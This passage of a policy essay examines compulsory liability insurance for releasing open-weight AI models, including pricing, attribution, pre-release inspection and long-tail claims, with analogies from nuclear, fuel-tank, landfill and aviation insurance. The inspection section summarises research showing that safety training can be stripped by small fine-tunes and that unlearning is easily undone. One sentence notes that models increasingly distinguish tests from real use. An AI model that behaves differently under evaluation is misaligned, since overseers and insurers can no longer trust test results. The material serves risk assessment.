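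Trout considers the speed of change a more serious problem than the lack of data, and the evidence from cyber insurance is discouraging. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, point out that hackers change their methods when their targets improve their defences, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. A surge in ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers and led to large premium increases. Trout replies that this problem will be smaller for AI because some AI accidents involve no attacker. That may be true of AI in general, but deliberate attacks are the main fear with open weights.

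Buying insurance probably wouldn't make developers a target, the way it can with kidnapping. Kidnappers may choose an insured victim and ask for more because they expect the insurer to pay, but someone who misuses a published model has nothing to gain from the developer's insurance.

The danger from a model can also grow after release, as users learn to get more out of the same weights. If the chance of a disaster is 0.1% in the first year and doubles every year, the expected loss on a $300 million limit over five years is about $9.3 million, compared with $1.5 million if the chance stays at 0.1%. But the chance could fall instead. Attackers might switch to a stronger model, and defenders might use newer AI to fix the weaknesses that the old one could exploit. An insurer that sets a price on release day has to guess which effect will be larger.

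### When every copy has the same flaw

Insurers can predict their total claims when losses on their policies are independent. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 businesses $1 million of cover each, and each business has a 1% chance of a full loss in a year. The insurer expects ten claims a year, costing $10 million, and would see more than 20 in a year less than once every 500 years on average.

Now suppose all 1,000 businesses run the same open-weight model, and there is a 1% chance each year that attackers find a flaw that affects every copy. The expected cost is still $10 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and owes $1 billion in the other. It needs far more capital for the same expected loss, so it has to charge more.

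In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, relying mostly on insurers' public statements about their cover. They concluded that dependence on a few underlying models was the clearest new obstacle to insuring AI. They thought other difficult cases either needed better security before insurers could cover them or were old problems, such as intentional wrongdoing. Their method can't show what insurers would pay on an actual claim, but their conclusion matches what insurers have said. Allen reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers couldn't afford a mistake by one AI provider that led to 1,000 or 10,000 losses.

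The developer's own policy is less exposed to a flaw shared by many copies of the model than the policies of the businesses that use it, because the developer's insurer owes at most $300 million under that policy, however many copies have the flaw. The insurer could owe more if it has also insured many of those businesses, or another developer that built its model from the same weights.

Open weights both reduce and increase this risk. The CrowdStrike outage of 2024 happened because one faulty update reached millions of computers within hours. No developer can push an update to copies of an open-weight model that other people run, so a single bad update can't break them all at once, but corrections also reach them slowly. An attacker who finds a flaw can also study the weights in private and prepare attacks on many businesses before anyone notices.

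### Proving which model caused the harm

An insurer pays a liability claim only if someone can connect the harm to its customer's model. If the attacker used a cloud service, the service's records may show which model they used. If the attacker ran a private copy, investigators may have to find the computer. They could then compare the file's cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, with that of the published model. Even a small alteration to the file changes the hash completely, but experts could often still identify the original model by comparing the weights.

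If investigators do not have the computer that ran the model, they see only the result of the attack. Developers can add a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, to the text their models produce, but the person who runs an open-weight model controls the software that adds it and can leave it out. A criminal who asks a model for advice and then carries out the attack by hand may leave no machine-written text.

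Even a victim who can identify the model usually has to show that the harm wouldn't have happened without it. If several other models could have given the attacker the same help, the developer can argue that its model made no difference. This defence is weaker for the first developer to release a model with a dangerous ability than for those that follow. Premiums could therefore be lower for each later model with the same ability, even though every extra model makes it harder to work out who is responsible.

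Weak evidence lowers the price, as in the earlier example where victims could trace only one disaster in four. The insurer might also find it cheaper to dispute claims than to help its customers make safer models. According to Trout, some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

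Courts could respond by relaxing the rules on proof, as California's Supreme Court did in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Many companies had made DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy, and the daughters couldn't tell which company had made the pills. The court let them collect from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. A similar rule for AI would compensate more victims, but it might be unfair. The DES pills were essentially identical, whereas models differ in what they can do, and a model's share of downloads may be very different from its share of misuse. Each insurer would also have to price disasters in which its customer's model might have played no part.

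Trout notes that the supply of liability insurance depends on law that stays stable or changes predictably, a lesson from the near collapse of the US market in the 1970s and 1980s. Insurers can't avoid legal uncertainty by studying the technology. A statute that specified who is liable and what victims must prove would let them concentrate on the model's risks.

### Four catastrophes that insurers have priced

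Trout studied how insurers had priced the risk of cyberattacks, pandemics, nuclear accidents and terrorism, mainly by comparing claims with premiums. He treated a loss ratio (the share of premiums paid out in claims) above 90% as a sign that the insurer had charged too little or had unexpectedly high claims.

Cyber insurers came through their first large shocks well. In 2017, WannaCry caused about $60 million of insured losses and NotPetya about $3 billion, but the industry's loss ratio was only 32.4%. Only about 5% of the insurers that write the largest and most complex policies had ratios above 100% between 2015 and 2017, and they usually recovered within a year or two. Ratios then rose sharply in 2020 and 2021. Trout blames the pandemic, which moved people to poorly protected home computers. If the surge in ransomware began in 2019, as Schwarcz and Wolff say, the pandemic can't be the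 whole explanation. Trout also acknowledges that cyber policies have many exclusions and low limits for catastrophes, and that a healthy overall ratio doesn't show that insurers charged each customer the right price.

How well insurers coped with COVID-19 depended on whether they had anticipated a pandemic. Life insurers, which include epidemics in their models, coped fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income suffered heavy losses because they hadn't expected long lockdowns. Many of them believed their policies excluded pandemics, but courts disagreed.

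Nuclear insurance is Trout's best example. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of operation. The US government's estimate at the time was once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers had been closer. This suggests that insurers can judge a rare risk with little data, but they may have been right partly because they were cautious. If a premium includes a charge for uncertainty, the frequency calculated from it will be higher than the one the insurer expected. The study also came two years after the Three Mile Island accident.

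Insurers failed most clearly to price terrorism. Before September 2001, most American commercial policies included it at no extra cost, even though earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The attacks of 11 September cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply. O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid more than 275 times as much per dollar of cover. Specialist companies have since built models of terrorist attacks. Underwriters consider these models very uncertain but better than nothing.

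Trout concludes that insurers handle known dangers fairly well, even when the odds are unclear, but do badly with dangers they haven't considered. This is encouraging for a law that names the disasters insurers must cover, since insurers couldn't overlook those disasters. But the two most successful examples, nuclear and life insurance, had advantages that open-weight insurance would lack. Nuclear insurers can inspect plants every year, and life insurers have centuries of epidemic records. Terrorism is a closer match, because the attackers are intelligent and insurers couldn't rely on frequent small claims to learn from.

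### Can a premium distinguish safe releases from dangerous ones?

Gopal and colleagues wanted each premium to depend on the model's measured ability to help cause a catastrophe. This would reward a developer for removing a dangerous ability only if the expected loss made up a large part of the premium. In the example with 100 independent policies, a model with a 1% chance of disaster costs almost 18 times as much to insure as one with a 0.01% chance. If the insurer has to hold the full limit, the riskier model costs only 17% more, so even perfect tests would have little effect on the price.

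Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would use such tests. They expect AI insurers to set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry, as most cyber insurers have done. Pricing this way can keep an insurer solvent, but customers save no money by improving their security. Few insurers have the expertise to assess an AI system, and those trying to win customers quickly have little reason to pay for it. Schwarcz and Wolff want governments to require audits, tests and reports of harm instead.

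Schwarcz and Wolff's argument fits ordinary businesses that use AI better than it fits covered releases. A cyber insurer may have thousands of customers, each with a large computer network that changes every week. The insurer of open-weight developers would have perhaps ten models a year to examine, and the weights wouldn't change after publication. Trout says insurers pay much closer attention to policies above about $100 million. With a $20 million premium, an insurer could afford to spend $1 million on testing each model. It would still need to know what the test results meant for the odds of a loss, and Schwarcz and Wolff's doubts are strongest on that point.

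Revenue would be an especially bad basis for charging these developers, because a university or charity with almost no sales would pay the least. Charging for the release itself would be better, though still crude. Trout (2024) proposed a compulsory, government-run scheme in which developers would pay a fee for each training run, based on effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for improvements in efficiency. A similar fee for each release would at least charge the developer for the decision that creates the risk.

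Trout argues that even crude prices would do some good, because a company whose premiums rise with the scale of a risky activity will do less of it, even if it gets no discount for being careful. He adds that insurers can refuse cover to customers that don't take certain precautions, as cyber insurers do with companies that don't require a second proof of identity at login (multi-factor authentication). Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, though he says he completed this research before he joined and that the company didn't fund it.

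The argument that premiums discourage risky activity is weaker for open weights. With a closed model, a premium based on usage falls when the developer serves fewer people. With an open-weight model, the premium can only discourage publication, and a flat price treats all releases alike. Suppose every covered release costs $20 million to insure. A developer that expects to gain $10 million from an almost harmless model won't publish it, while one that expects to gain $50 million from a much more dangerous model will. The price reduces the number of releases, but it removes the least profitable ones, regardless of how dangerous they are. Refusing cover to developers that skip basic precautions would do more to separate careful developers from careless ones, as the Texas bonds seem to have done.

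A developer that gives its model away has no customers to whom it can pass on the premium. A closed developer can charge a biology company more than a bakery if the insurer considers it riskier, and it can turn away customers who aren't worth the extra cost. An open-weight developer can't do either, so it has to pay the whole premium from other funds. Nvidia could treat the premium as a cost of selling chips, a start-up might pay it to attract investors, and a non-profit laboratory would need a donor. Cloud companies that host the model do have paying customers, and they could charge them according to risk and pass some of the money to the developer. They would have no reason to do so voluntarily when they can download the weights for free, so the developer would have to require payment in its licence. Many developers would then say the model was no longer open.

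## Inspecting a model before release

The insurer of an open-weight model has most of its power before release, when it can still refuse to issue the policy. How much it can achieve depends on what an inspection can reveal and on whether the insurer wants to closely examine a customer it could lose to a competitor.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes what a developer should check before publishing a highly capable model. An underwriter could use most of the same evidence. The paper was written by staff at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the GLM models. Z.AI might have to buy cover under a compulsory rule, so it has an interest in standards that it can meet.

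### What the model can do without its safeguards

Because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, the underwriter needs to know what the model can do without them. If the model refuses a tester's request for help with a weapon, the tester learns that the safeguards work, but not whether the model could have given a useful answer.

Tse and colleagues recommend that testers tamper with the model as an attacker would, then measure how much it helps with a biological or cyber attack. Testers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a small set of chosen examples, or edit its weights directly. Ordinary tests give only a lower bound on the worst a model can do, and tampering gives a closer estimate. OpenAI researchers took this approach in 2025 by adapting open-weight models for biological and cyber misuse and comparing them with other open and closed models. Such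 testing requires full access to the weights, which a developer can easily give its insurer before release.

The result is only an estimate, because testers may have weeks while attackers will have years to find better methods. According to Tse and colleagues, advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may not show how a model will behave after release. They add that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards grows with its size. Testing only the safeguarded version would therefore mislead an insurer most about large models, which are the most likely to need cover.

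Few criminals have the expensive hardware and expertise needed to fine-tune and run the largest models. But one professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for people with much less skill. Thousands of stripped models are already on Hugging Face, so the underwriter should assume that someone will do the same to the model being inspected.

### How long the safeguards last

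A developer may ask for a lower premium because its safeguards are hard to remove, but the evidence for this is poor for most safeguards. Tse and colleagues report that a small number of harmful examples can undo safety training, and that an attacker can get the model itself to write them. "Unlearning" methods, meant to make trained models forget dangerous knowledge, tend to hide it instead of removing it. Researchers have defeated some of the best of these methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tests of durability can also make safeguards look harder to remove than they are. Casper et al., in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list 16 unsolved technical problems and describe research on safety tools for open-weight models as limited.

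Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better than trying to fix a model after training. Tse and colleagues say that models trained on filtered data resist harmful fine-tuning far more strongly and do no worse on unrelated tasks. In the worked example, this sort of precaution costs $5 million, and the outcome depends on whether the insurer can verify it. The insurer could read the developer's records of what it removed. It could also pay testers to teach the model the missing material and measure how much work that takes. Neither check is conclusive, because the records may be incomplete and researchers haven't established which training material produces which abilities. A user can also supply the missing information by giving the model documents or a search tool.

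An imperfect inspection could still give the start-up enough reason to filter its training data. Suppose the insurer charges $5 million for $2 billion of cover if the model passes and $20 million if it fails. If a filtered model passes 80% of the time and an unfiltered one passes 20% of the time, filtering lowers the expected premium by $9 million, which is more than it costs. If the pass rates are 60% and 40%, filtering saves only $3 million and the start-up skips it. Filtering is worthwhile only if the two rates differ by about 33 percentage points or more. This assumes that the model is inspected once. A developer that could go from insurer to insurer until its model passed would have much less reason to filter. Filtering also has to happen before training, so developers need to know what insurers will look for months before they apply for cover.

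### Comparing the model with those already public

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes broad agreement that people should judge open releases by their marginal risk, which is how much a release raises or lowers a danger compared with what is already available. If other models offer the same abilities cheaply, a new one adds little risk. Tse and colleagues would therefore require the most testing, including an outside audit, for open-weight models that surpass the best closed ones, and much less for those well behind them. They note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare a model with what is already available.

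An insurer has its own reason to compare a model's risks with those of existing models, because the result affects whether a court would hold the developer responsible. The best closed models are a poor benchmark because their developers can ban an attacker, so an open-weight model may add a lot of risk even when a stronger closed one exists. A better benchmark would be other open-weight models, including versions whose safeguards people have removed.

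Small additions to risk also accumulate, as Tse and colleagues warn. An insurer might approve 20 releases because each adds only 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, but together they would add about 2 percentage points.

### Staged release and incident plans

In August 2026 Z.AI released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access while keeping the weights private, and published them only after finishing its safety evaluations. An insurer could follow the same steps in a policy, covering the closed phase first and setting a price for covering the weights later. Monitored use would show how often people attempt misuse and which tricks get past the safeguards. It would reveal less about criminals who plan to run the model privately, because they have good reason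 to wait for the weights. Tse and colleagues don't report what the partners found, and a single release couldn't show whether staging prevents harm.

The insurer can also ask how the developer would respond to an incident. The developer of a closed model can plan to shut it down, but an open-weight developer has to depend on other people. It can ask hosting platforms to remove dangerous versions, exchange warnings with other developers and study misuse of similar closed models for clues about its own. The insurer could read this plan and rehearse it with the developer, but a rehearsal wouldn't show how much damage the plan would prevent once thousands of people had copies of the model.

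### How little of this evidence developers produce

A review from RAND, an American research organisation, suggests that insurers would find most developers unprepared. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing evaluation practices, designed largely for closed models, miss the risks specific to open weights. They propose four standards (PE1 to PE4) for "proportional evaluation", meaning testing that takes those risks into account. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that one met all four standards and most met none.

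The result measures developers against standards that were new when the review came out, and many of the 37 families may be too weak to need insurance. Developers may also have run tests that they never published, which an insurer could ask to see in confidence. Even so, if a law took effect now, insurers would have little evidence about most models. They could require the missing tests as a condition of cover, and developers would have to pay for them before releasing a model.

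### Do insurers make their customers safer?

Good evidence helps only if the insurer acts on it. Two law professors, Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argued in 2012 that insurers often do. As Trout summarises their argument, insurers, like regulators, decide which precautions are worthwhile and check whether customers take them, and, like courts, verify harm and work out who caused it. Supporters cite insurers that enforced safety codes, audited companies, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter regulation.

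Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, also law professors, set out the limits of this argument in 2022. Trout cites their examples of insurers that failed to limit moral hazard, charged too little to win customers, encouraged box-ticking and helped customers hide information. Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, so they disagree mainly about how often and under what conditions.

Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, give some of the most familiar examples of insurers promoting safety. A fire insurer founded in Philadelphia in 1752 encouraged people to build in brick. In 1959, car insurers set up an institute that rated vehicles for crash safety and lobbied for airbags, which the three writers say contributed to a 90% fall in deaths per mile over the century. All three writers have ties to the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company,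 which would gain from a larger insurance market. Their examples show that insurers have promoted safety, but not how much difference this made, because roads, medicine and federal rules improved over the same century. The best-known study of compulsory motor insurance suggested that cover made drivers less careful.

Trout gives a better reason to expect insurers to help. A fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours. The owner has little reason to care about that, but an insurer that covers the whole street pays fewer claims when fires don't spread. Similarly, an insurer of most AI developers would benefit from paying for a safety method that all of them could use, while an insurer of only one or two would mostly be helping its rivals' customers.

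The sceptics' closest precedent is cyber insurance. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that cyber insurers did little to reduce their customers' overall exposure to attacks. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers couldn't tell how often they happened or what they cost. Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires that often missed how a company had set up protections such as encryption. They also struggled to learn which protections worked, because their own lawyers sometimes kept details of the customer's protections out of the record.

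With so few open-weight releases, insurers could inspect each one more closely, but they would have almost no claims from which to learn which precautions work. Trout takes cyber insurers' newer scanning and security requirements as evidence that they can learn, though it took them two decades. Both sides want the law to require companies to disclose more. Trout says data-breach reporting laws pushed insurers and their customers back towards preventing harm, and Schwarcz and Wolff think mandatory reporting would have improved cyber insurance if it had started 20 years earlier.

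### Fuel tanks in Michigan

The best evidence that insurers can make customers safer comes from filling stations. Federal rules issued in 1988 required owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they had at least $1 million of cover for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up public funds to provide it. Owners paid a flat fee, typically about $100 a year per tank, whatever the tank's condition. By the mid-1990s the Michigan and Illinois funds were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax to rescue its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 owners there had to buy private insurance.

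*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to test whether private insurers reduced leaks. The insurers charged according to risk. One charged $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. At its prices, the owner of three 25-year-old tanks could save about $3,300 in a year by replacing them, and replacing them a year early cost about $2,700. In Illinois, replacing tanks would not have lowered the owner's flat fee.

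| State | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1990–94 | Leaks per 100 sites a year, 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan (private insurance from 1995) | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois (public fund throughout) | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana (public fund throughout) | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal standards gave owners until the end of 1998 to upgrade or close old tanks. Yin and colleagues estimated that the extra fall in Michigan avoided more than 3,000 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs. Sites closed at similar rates in all three states, so a higher closure rate does not explain Michigan's extra fall. About half of Michigan's extra improvement over Illinois came from sites that stayed open, where owners took more old tanks out of use. The rest came from owners closing the sites that leaked most.

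Only Michigan switched to private insurance, so something else that happened there around 1995 could explain part of the result. Michigan also started with older tanks and more leaks, which gave it more room to improve but can't easily explain why its leak rate fell below that of Illinois in most of the later years. Owners with private insurance might have hidden leaks to avoid higher premiums, but they risked fines of $11,000 a day and would have struggled to sell a contaminated site. Yin and colleagues wanted other researchers to repeat the study in the nine states that had since closed their funds.

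The study compares two kinds of cover, so it shows the advantage of pricing by risk over charging a flat fee, not the effect of being insured. It is a reason to avoid a public fund that charges every AI developer the same. A related paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), found that insurance could also work where fines and safety mandates failed. Small companies escaped fines by going bankrupt, and companies ignored the mandates.

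An open-weight developer can't replace its model after release the way a station owner can replace an old tank, so its position is closer to that of an owner choosing a new one. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one and saved more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, in present value. Tank insurers could offer that discount because engineers knew that old steel corrodes and that a second wall contains leaks. Data filtering is the most promising equivalent for models, but no insurer knows how much it reduces the chance of a disaster.

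### Who should choose and pay the inspector?

Independent verification organisations, the licensed private auditors in many US proposals, could carry out the same tests as an insurer. Weil compares them with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities could choose which agency rated them, so the agencies were under pressure to be lenient. Supporters say the government could revoke the licences of lenient auditors. Weil answers that this would take a public body able to review the auditors' technical judgments, and the lack of such a body was a main reason for using private auditors.

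Supporters also point to Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods and charges the manufacturers. According to Weil, it earned its reputation while answering to the fire insurers who backed its creation in 1894. He thinks it still works because a fault would usually hurt the people who buy the goods, so they look for its mark. But an AI-enabled cyberattack may hurt people who have never used the model. Weil would therefore have the insurer hire the specialists, or even the same auditing firm, so that they answer to a client with its own money at stake.

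Insurers compete for customers too. Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and clients to press AI insurers for quick, undemanding assessments, as they did in the cyber market. Weil relies on claims to punish insurers for giving in, but claims do little to deter them when disasters are rare. Suppose an insurer sells ten developers $2 billion of cover each for $10 million, half the fair price if each model has a 1% chance of disaster that year. The insurer collects $100 million and has about a 90% chance of paying nothing that year. Its managers could look successful for years while driving out a competitor that inspected models properly.

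Weil thinks the government could check that insurers are solvent without AI expertise. But how much money an insurer should hold depends on how likely its customers' models are to cause a disaster, so a regulator would need either its own view of that risk or a crude rule. It could make insurers hold the full limit of every policy, which would be safe but make cover much more expensive. Weil accepts that for the most extreme risks an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor, because neither could pay the claims. He wants insurers to disclose their assessments of those risks and be liable for false ones, with public oversight as well.

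Insurers are probably the better inspectors for losses they could pay, but lawmakers could also combine them with licensed auditors. If the insurer chose and paid the auditor, the auditor would have less reason to please the developer. Requiring developers to tell each new insurer about earlier failed inspections would make it harder to shop around for a lenient one. A single pool of insurers, like the one that inspects nuclear plants, would remove competition between insurers, but a developer it wrongly refused would have nowhere else to buy cover.

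## Paying claims that arrive years after release

Liability policies usually last 12 months, but people can keep using a published model indefinitely. A year's cover can therefore leave most of the danger uninsured, even if the insurer inspects the model thoroughly and charges the right price. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and seven years later it was still among the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. A developer that bought one year of cover and then let it lapse would have met the condition on release, but people would go on using the model after the cover ended.

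Unlike an uninsured airliner, which the state can ground, a published model can't be withdrawn when the developer's insurance lapses. The state can therefore enforce insurance as a condition of release only once, so lawmakers who want money to be available for claims in year eight have to secure it before publication.

### Ten years of risk and one year of premium

Suppose a model has a 0.2% chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $1 billion, and the developer's policy has a $1 billion limit. The chance of a disaster within ten years is 1 − 0.998¹⁰, or 1.98%, so the expected loss over that period is $19.8 million. The fair premium for a one-year policy is $2 million. If the developer needs only that policy to publish the model, it pays for about a tenth of the ten-year risk.

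The difference is large enough to change how the start-up with $100 million behaves. A $5 million precaution that removes three-quarters of the risk would cut the one-year premium by $1.5 million. If the start-up then let its cover lapse but stayed in business, the precaution would also protect its own assets for the other nine years, which is worth about $1.3 million. The total saving of $2.8 million is less than the precaution costs, so the start-up would skip it. If the start-up had to pay for all ten years of cover before publishing, the precaution would save $14.8 million and be worth taking.

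Even if a start-up survives long enough to pay for yearly renewals, its insurer may refuse to renew. If someone discovered in the third year how to make the model much more useful to attackers, the insurer would raise the premium steeply or withdraw, and the model would lose its cover just as it became more dangerous.

### Which date the policy goes by

An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy period, even if the victim claims years later, while a claims-made policy covers claims that arrive during the policy period. Under a claims-made policy, the loss must also fall on or after a "retroactive date" in the policy, according to *Claims-Made vs. Occurrence Policy*, a guide from the American insurer The Hartford. *Claims-Made vs. Occurrence Insurance*, a guide from the broker Vertikal RMS, lists general liability and commercial vehicle cover as usually occurrence-based,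 and professional and cyber cover as usually claims-made. Cover for a published model could plausibly take either form.

An extended reporting period gives victims more time to claim after a claims-made policy ends. The Hartford says it generally lasts 30 to 60 days. Policyholders can buy a longer one, but usually only within 30 to 60 days of the policy's expiry, according to Progressive's *What is extended reporting period insurance?*.

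The table shows what each policy would pay if the developer's cover ended after the third year.

| Policy | Harm in year 2, claim in year 6 | Harm in year 5, claim in year 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Pays | Pays nothing |
| Claims-made with a 60-day extension | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| Claims-made with a five-year extension | Pays | Pays only if the policy insures the act of release |

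An occurrence policy deals with the delay between harm and claim, which could be long if investigators need years to trace an attack to a model, but not with the delay between release and harm. Whether a claims-made policy with an extended reporting period covers later harm depends on its wording. Some policies require the injury to happen before the policy ends, and others only require the policyholder's mistake to happen by then. Under the second kind, if the mistake is publishing the weights, a long extension would cover harm that came later.

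A statute could remove doubt about which insurer pays by making the release the insured event. The developer's insurer on that date would then pay no matter when the harm occurred. Insurers have reason to dislike such open-ended promises. American insurers spent decades paying asbestos claims under old occurrence policies, and in 1986 the industry introduced a claims-made version of its standard general liability policy.

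### When the developer closes, is sold or stops paying

An occurrence policy can still pay claims after the company that bought it has dissolved. In *Anderson v. Krafft-Murphy* (2013), people with asbestos claims sought payment from the insurance of a plastering contractor that had dissolved in 1999. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the contractor's unused policies were still property, and that a court could appoint a receiver so the claims could proceed. A claims-made policy would have been worthless by then. When a developer with a claims-made policy closes, somebody has to buy a longer reporting period within weeks, and a bankruptcy trustee has little reason to spend creditors' money on it.

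If a buyer takes over the whole company, the company's liabilities normally come with it. Buyers often insist on run-off cover for later claims against the directors over conduct before the sale. Business Law Today's *Coverage Cutoffs in M&A Transactions* says that this cover often lasts six years, with one limit for all claims in that time. But a buyer may take only the valuable parts of a company, as in 2024, when Microsoft hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid to license its models without buying the company. After a similar deal with an open-weight developer, the remaining company would still be liable for the published model but might have little income to pay for insurance.

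Even a developer that stays in business can create a gap in its cover by changing insurers. PropertyCasualty360's *Claims-made vs. Occurrence coverages* (2023) discusses a business that replaced claims-made cover reaching back to 2002 with an occurrence policy that began on 18 April 2022. Unless the business had bought a longer reporting period, neither policy would cover a claim made in 2023 for an incident in 2021, because the old policy would have ended and the new one would not cover incidents before it began.

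If the developer stops paying premiums, an ordinary insurer can cancel the policy. A law could forbid this, and American rules on hazardous waste already do in some circumstances.

### Thirty years of care for closed landfills

For 30 years after a hazardous-waste landfill in the United States closes, its owner must normally check the groundwater and maintain the cap that keeps rain out. Federal regulations require the owner to show in advance that money will be available for this work, and accept much the same guarantees as Florida's law.

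Under the rules, an insurer that covers a site's after-care can cancel only for unpaid premiums, after giving the owner and the regulator 120 days' notice. It can't cancel if, before the notice runs out, the owner enters bankruptcy or the regulator decides that the site is abandoned. A new owner can take over the policy. If a bank declines to extend a letter of credit and the owner doesn't find a replacement within 90 days, the regulator can draw the money.

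An AI law could copy these terms to stop a bankruptcy from ending the cover, but they would also change the price. An insurer that couldn't drop a bankrupt start-up would expect to lose several years of premiums, so it would probably ask for them in advance. A bank that might have to pay $1 billion because a start-up had failed to renew a document would want security that the start-up doesn't have.

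The record of the landfill rules is mixed. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general reported in *RCRA Financial Assurance for Closure and Post-Closure* (2001) that state officials expected many landfills to need care for more than 30 years, yet most of the states it examined had no process for deciding when to extend the period. Some owners had also underestimated their costs. Guarantors can also fail. In June 2000 the US Treasury withdrew its approval of Frontier Insurance, which provided much of the financial assurance for Safety-Kleen, a company that ran hazardous-waste sites across the country. Safety-Kleen filed for bankruptcy within days of the withdrawal.

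Landfill care is easier to fund than AI liability. Every closed landfill needs care, and an engineer can estimate the yearly cost, so the owner can save for it. A published model will probably never cause a disaster, but one would cost far more than the developer could save. Landfill owners must also have cover for injuries to neighbours, at least $3 million per incident for gradual pollution, but that duty normally ends when the site closes. The rules therefore guarantee money for three decades of maintenance, while victims' claims, the closer equivalent of AI liability, depend on whatever the owner still has.

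Congress once tried to fill that gap by collecting money in advance. The Superfund law of 1980 taxed hazardous waste at $2.13 a ton when it reached a disposal site, and the money went into a fund that was to take over the liabilities of properly closed sites. Congress repealed the tax and the fund in 1986, too soon to learn whether the tax would have covered decades of claims.

### A time limit for old aircraft

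Lawmakers can also shorten the period during which claims are possible. American makers of small aircraft blamed lawsuits over old planes for the collapse of their industry, which built about 17,800 aircraft in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1993. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 barred most claims against the maker once an aircraft was 18 years old, with a new 18-year period for each replacement part. It applies to planes with fewer than 20 passenger seats that don't fly scheduled services.

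Cessna had said it would return if Congress passed such a law, and it opened a new factory in Kansas in 1996. American makers shipped about 2,800 aircraft in 2000, three times as many as in 1994 but only a sixth of the 1978 figure. The economy was also booming, so the Act can't explain the whole increase. The weak recovery also suggests that lawsuits were only one reason for the collapse.

Safety did not get worse. The accident rate in general aviation fell from about 9 per 100,000 flying hours in 1994 to fewer than 7 in 2000, though it had been falling for decades. Helland and Tabarrok (2012), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, had a better test because owners lost the right to sue the maker when their aircraft turned 18. They found that the chance of an accident fell at that point, and attributed this to owners and pilots taking more care once they could no longer expect compensation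 from the maker.

This result is hard to apply to open weights. Pilots can prevent many accidents and may die in the ones that happen, whereas someone who uses a model to attack a hospital has no interest in preventing the harm. The hospital might improve its defences if it knew it could not sue, but it can do much less about an attack than a pilot can about a crash.

Congress also let people who were not aboard the aircraft sue after the 18-year limit, so someone on the ground can still sue the maker of a 40-year-old plane. Most victims of a misused model would be bystanders too. An AI law that closely followed the Act would cut off claims by businesses that chose to run an old model but keep claims by bystanders, so it would barely reduce the risk that the developer's insurer has to cover.

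The EU's Product Liability Directive ends a manufacturer's liability ten years after the product reaches the market, or after 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, with no exception for bystanders. If courts accept that weights are a product, these limits already apply to them, and a ten-year policy bought at release would roughly match the standard limit.

### Genetically modified organisms

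Genetically modified crops are a closer physical parallel to open weights than aircraft or landfills are, because they can reproduce and spread beyond the field where they were planted. The reinsurer Gen Re (2015) reports in its *Insurance Issues* series that the public's fears include irreversible release and modified plants crossing with others, and that insurers are reluctant to take on the risk.

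Germany's Gene Technology Act (*GenTG*) of 1990 deals with the liability question that remains open for AI. An operator must pay for death, injury or property damage caused by the properties that genetic engineering gave an organism, even without proof of carelessness. The operator owes the full amount even if a third party's actions contributed to the harm. The Act caps total liability at €85 million. It also provides for compulsory financial security, including from those responsible for releasing an organism into the environment.

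That last duty has never taken effect, because it needs a government ordinance and no government has issued one. Germany approved field trials anyway. According to a briefing published by Mechthild Rawert (2008), a Social Democratic member of parliament, plans for a compensation fund or an insurance scheme failed quickly because seed companies, farmers who used the technology and insurers were all unwilling. Her account may be partisan, because her party had been arguing with its coalition partner over the law, but insurers' own statements support what she says about insurers.

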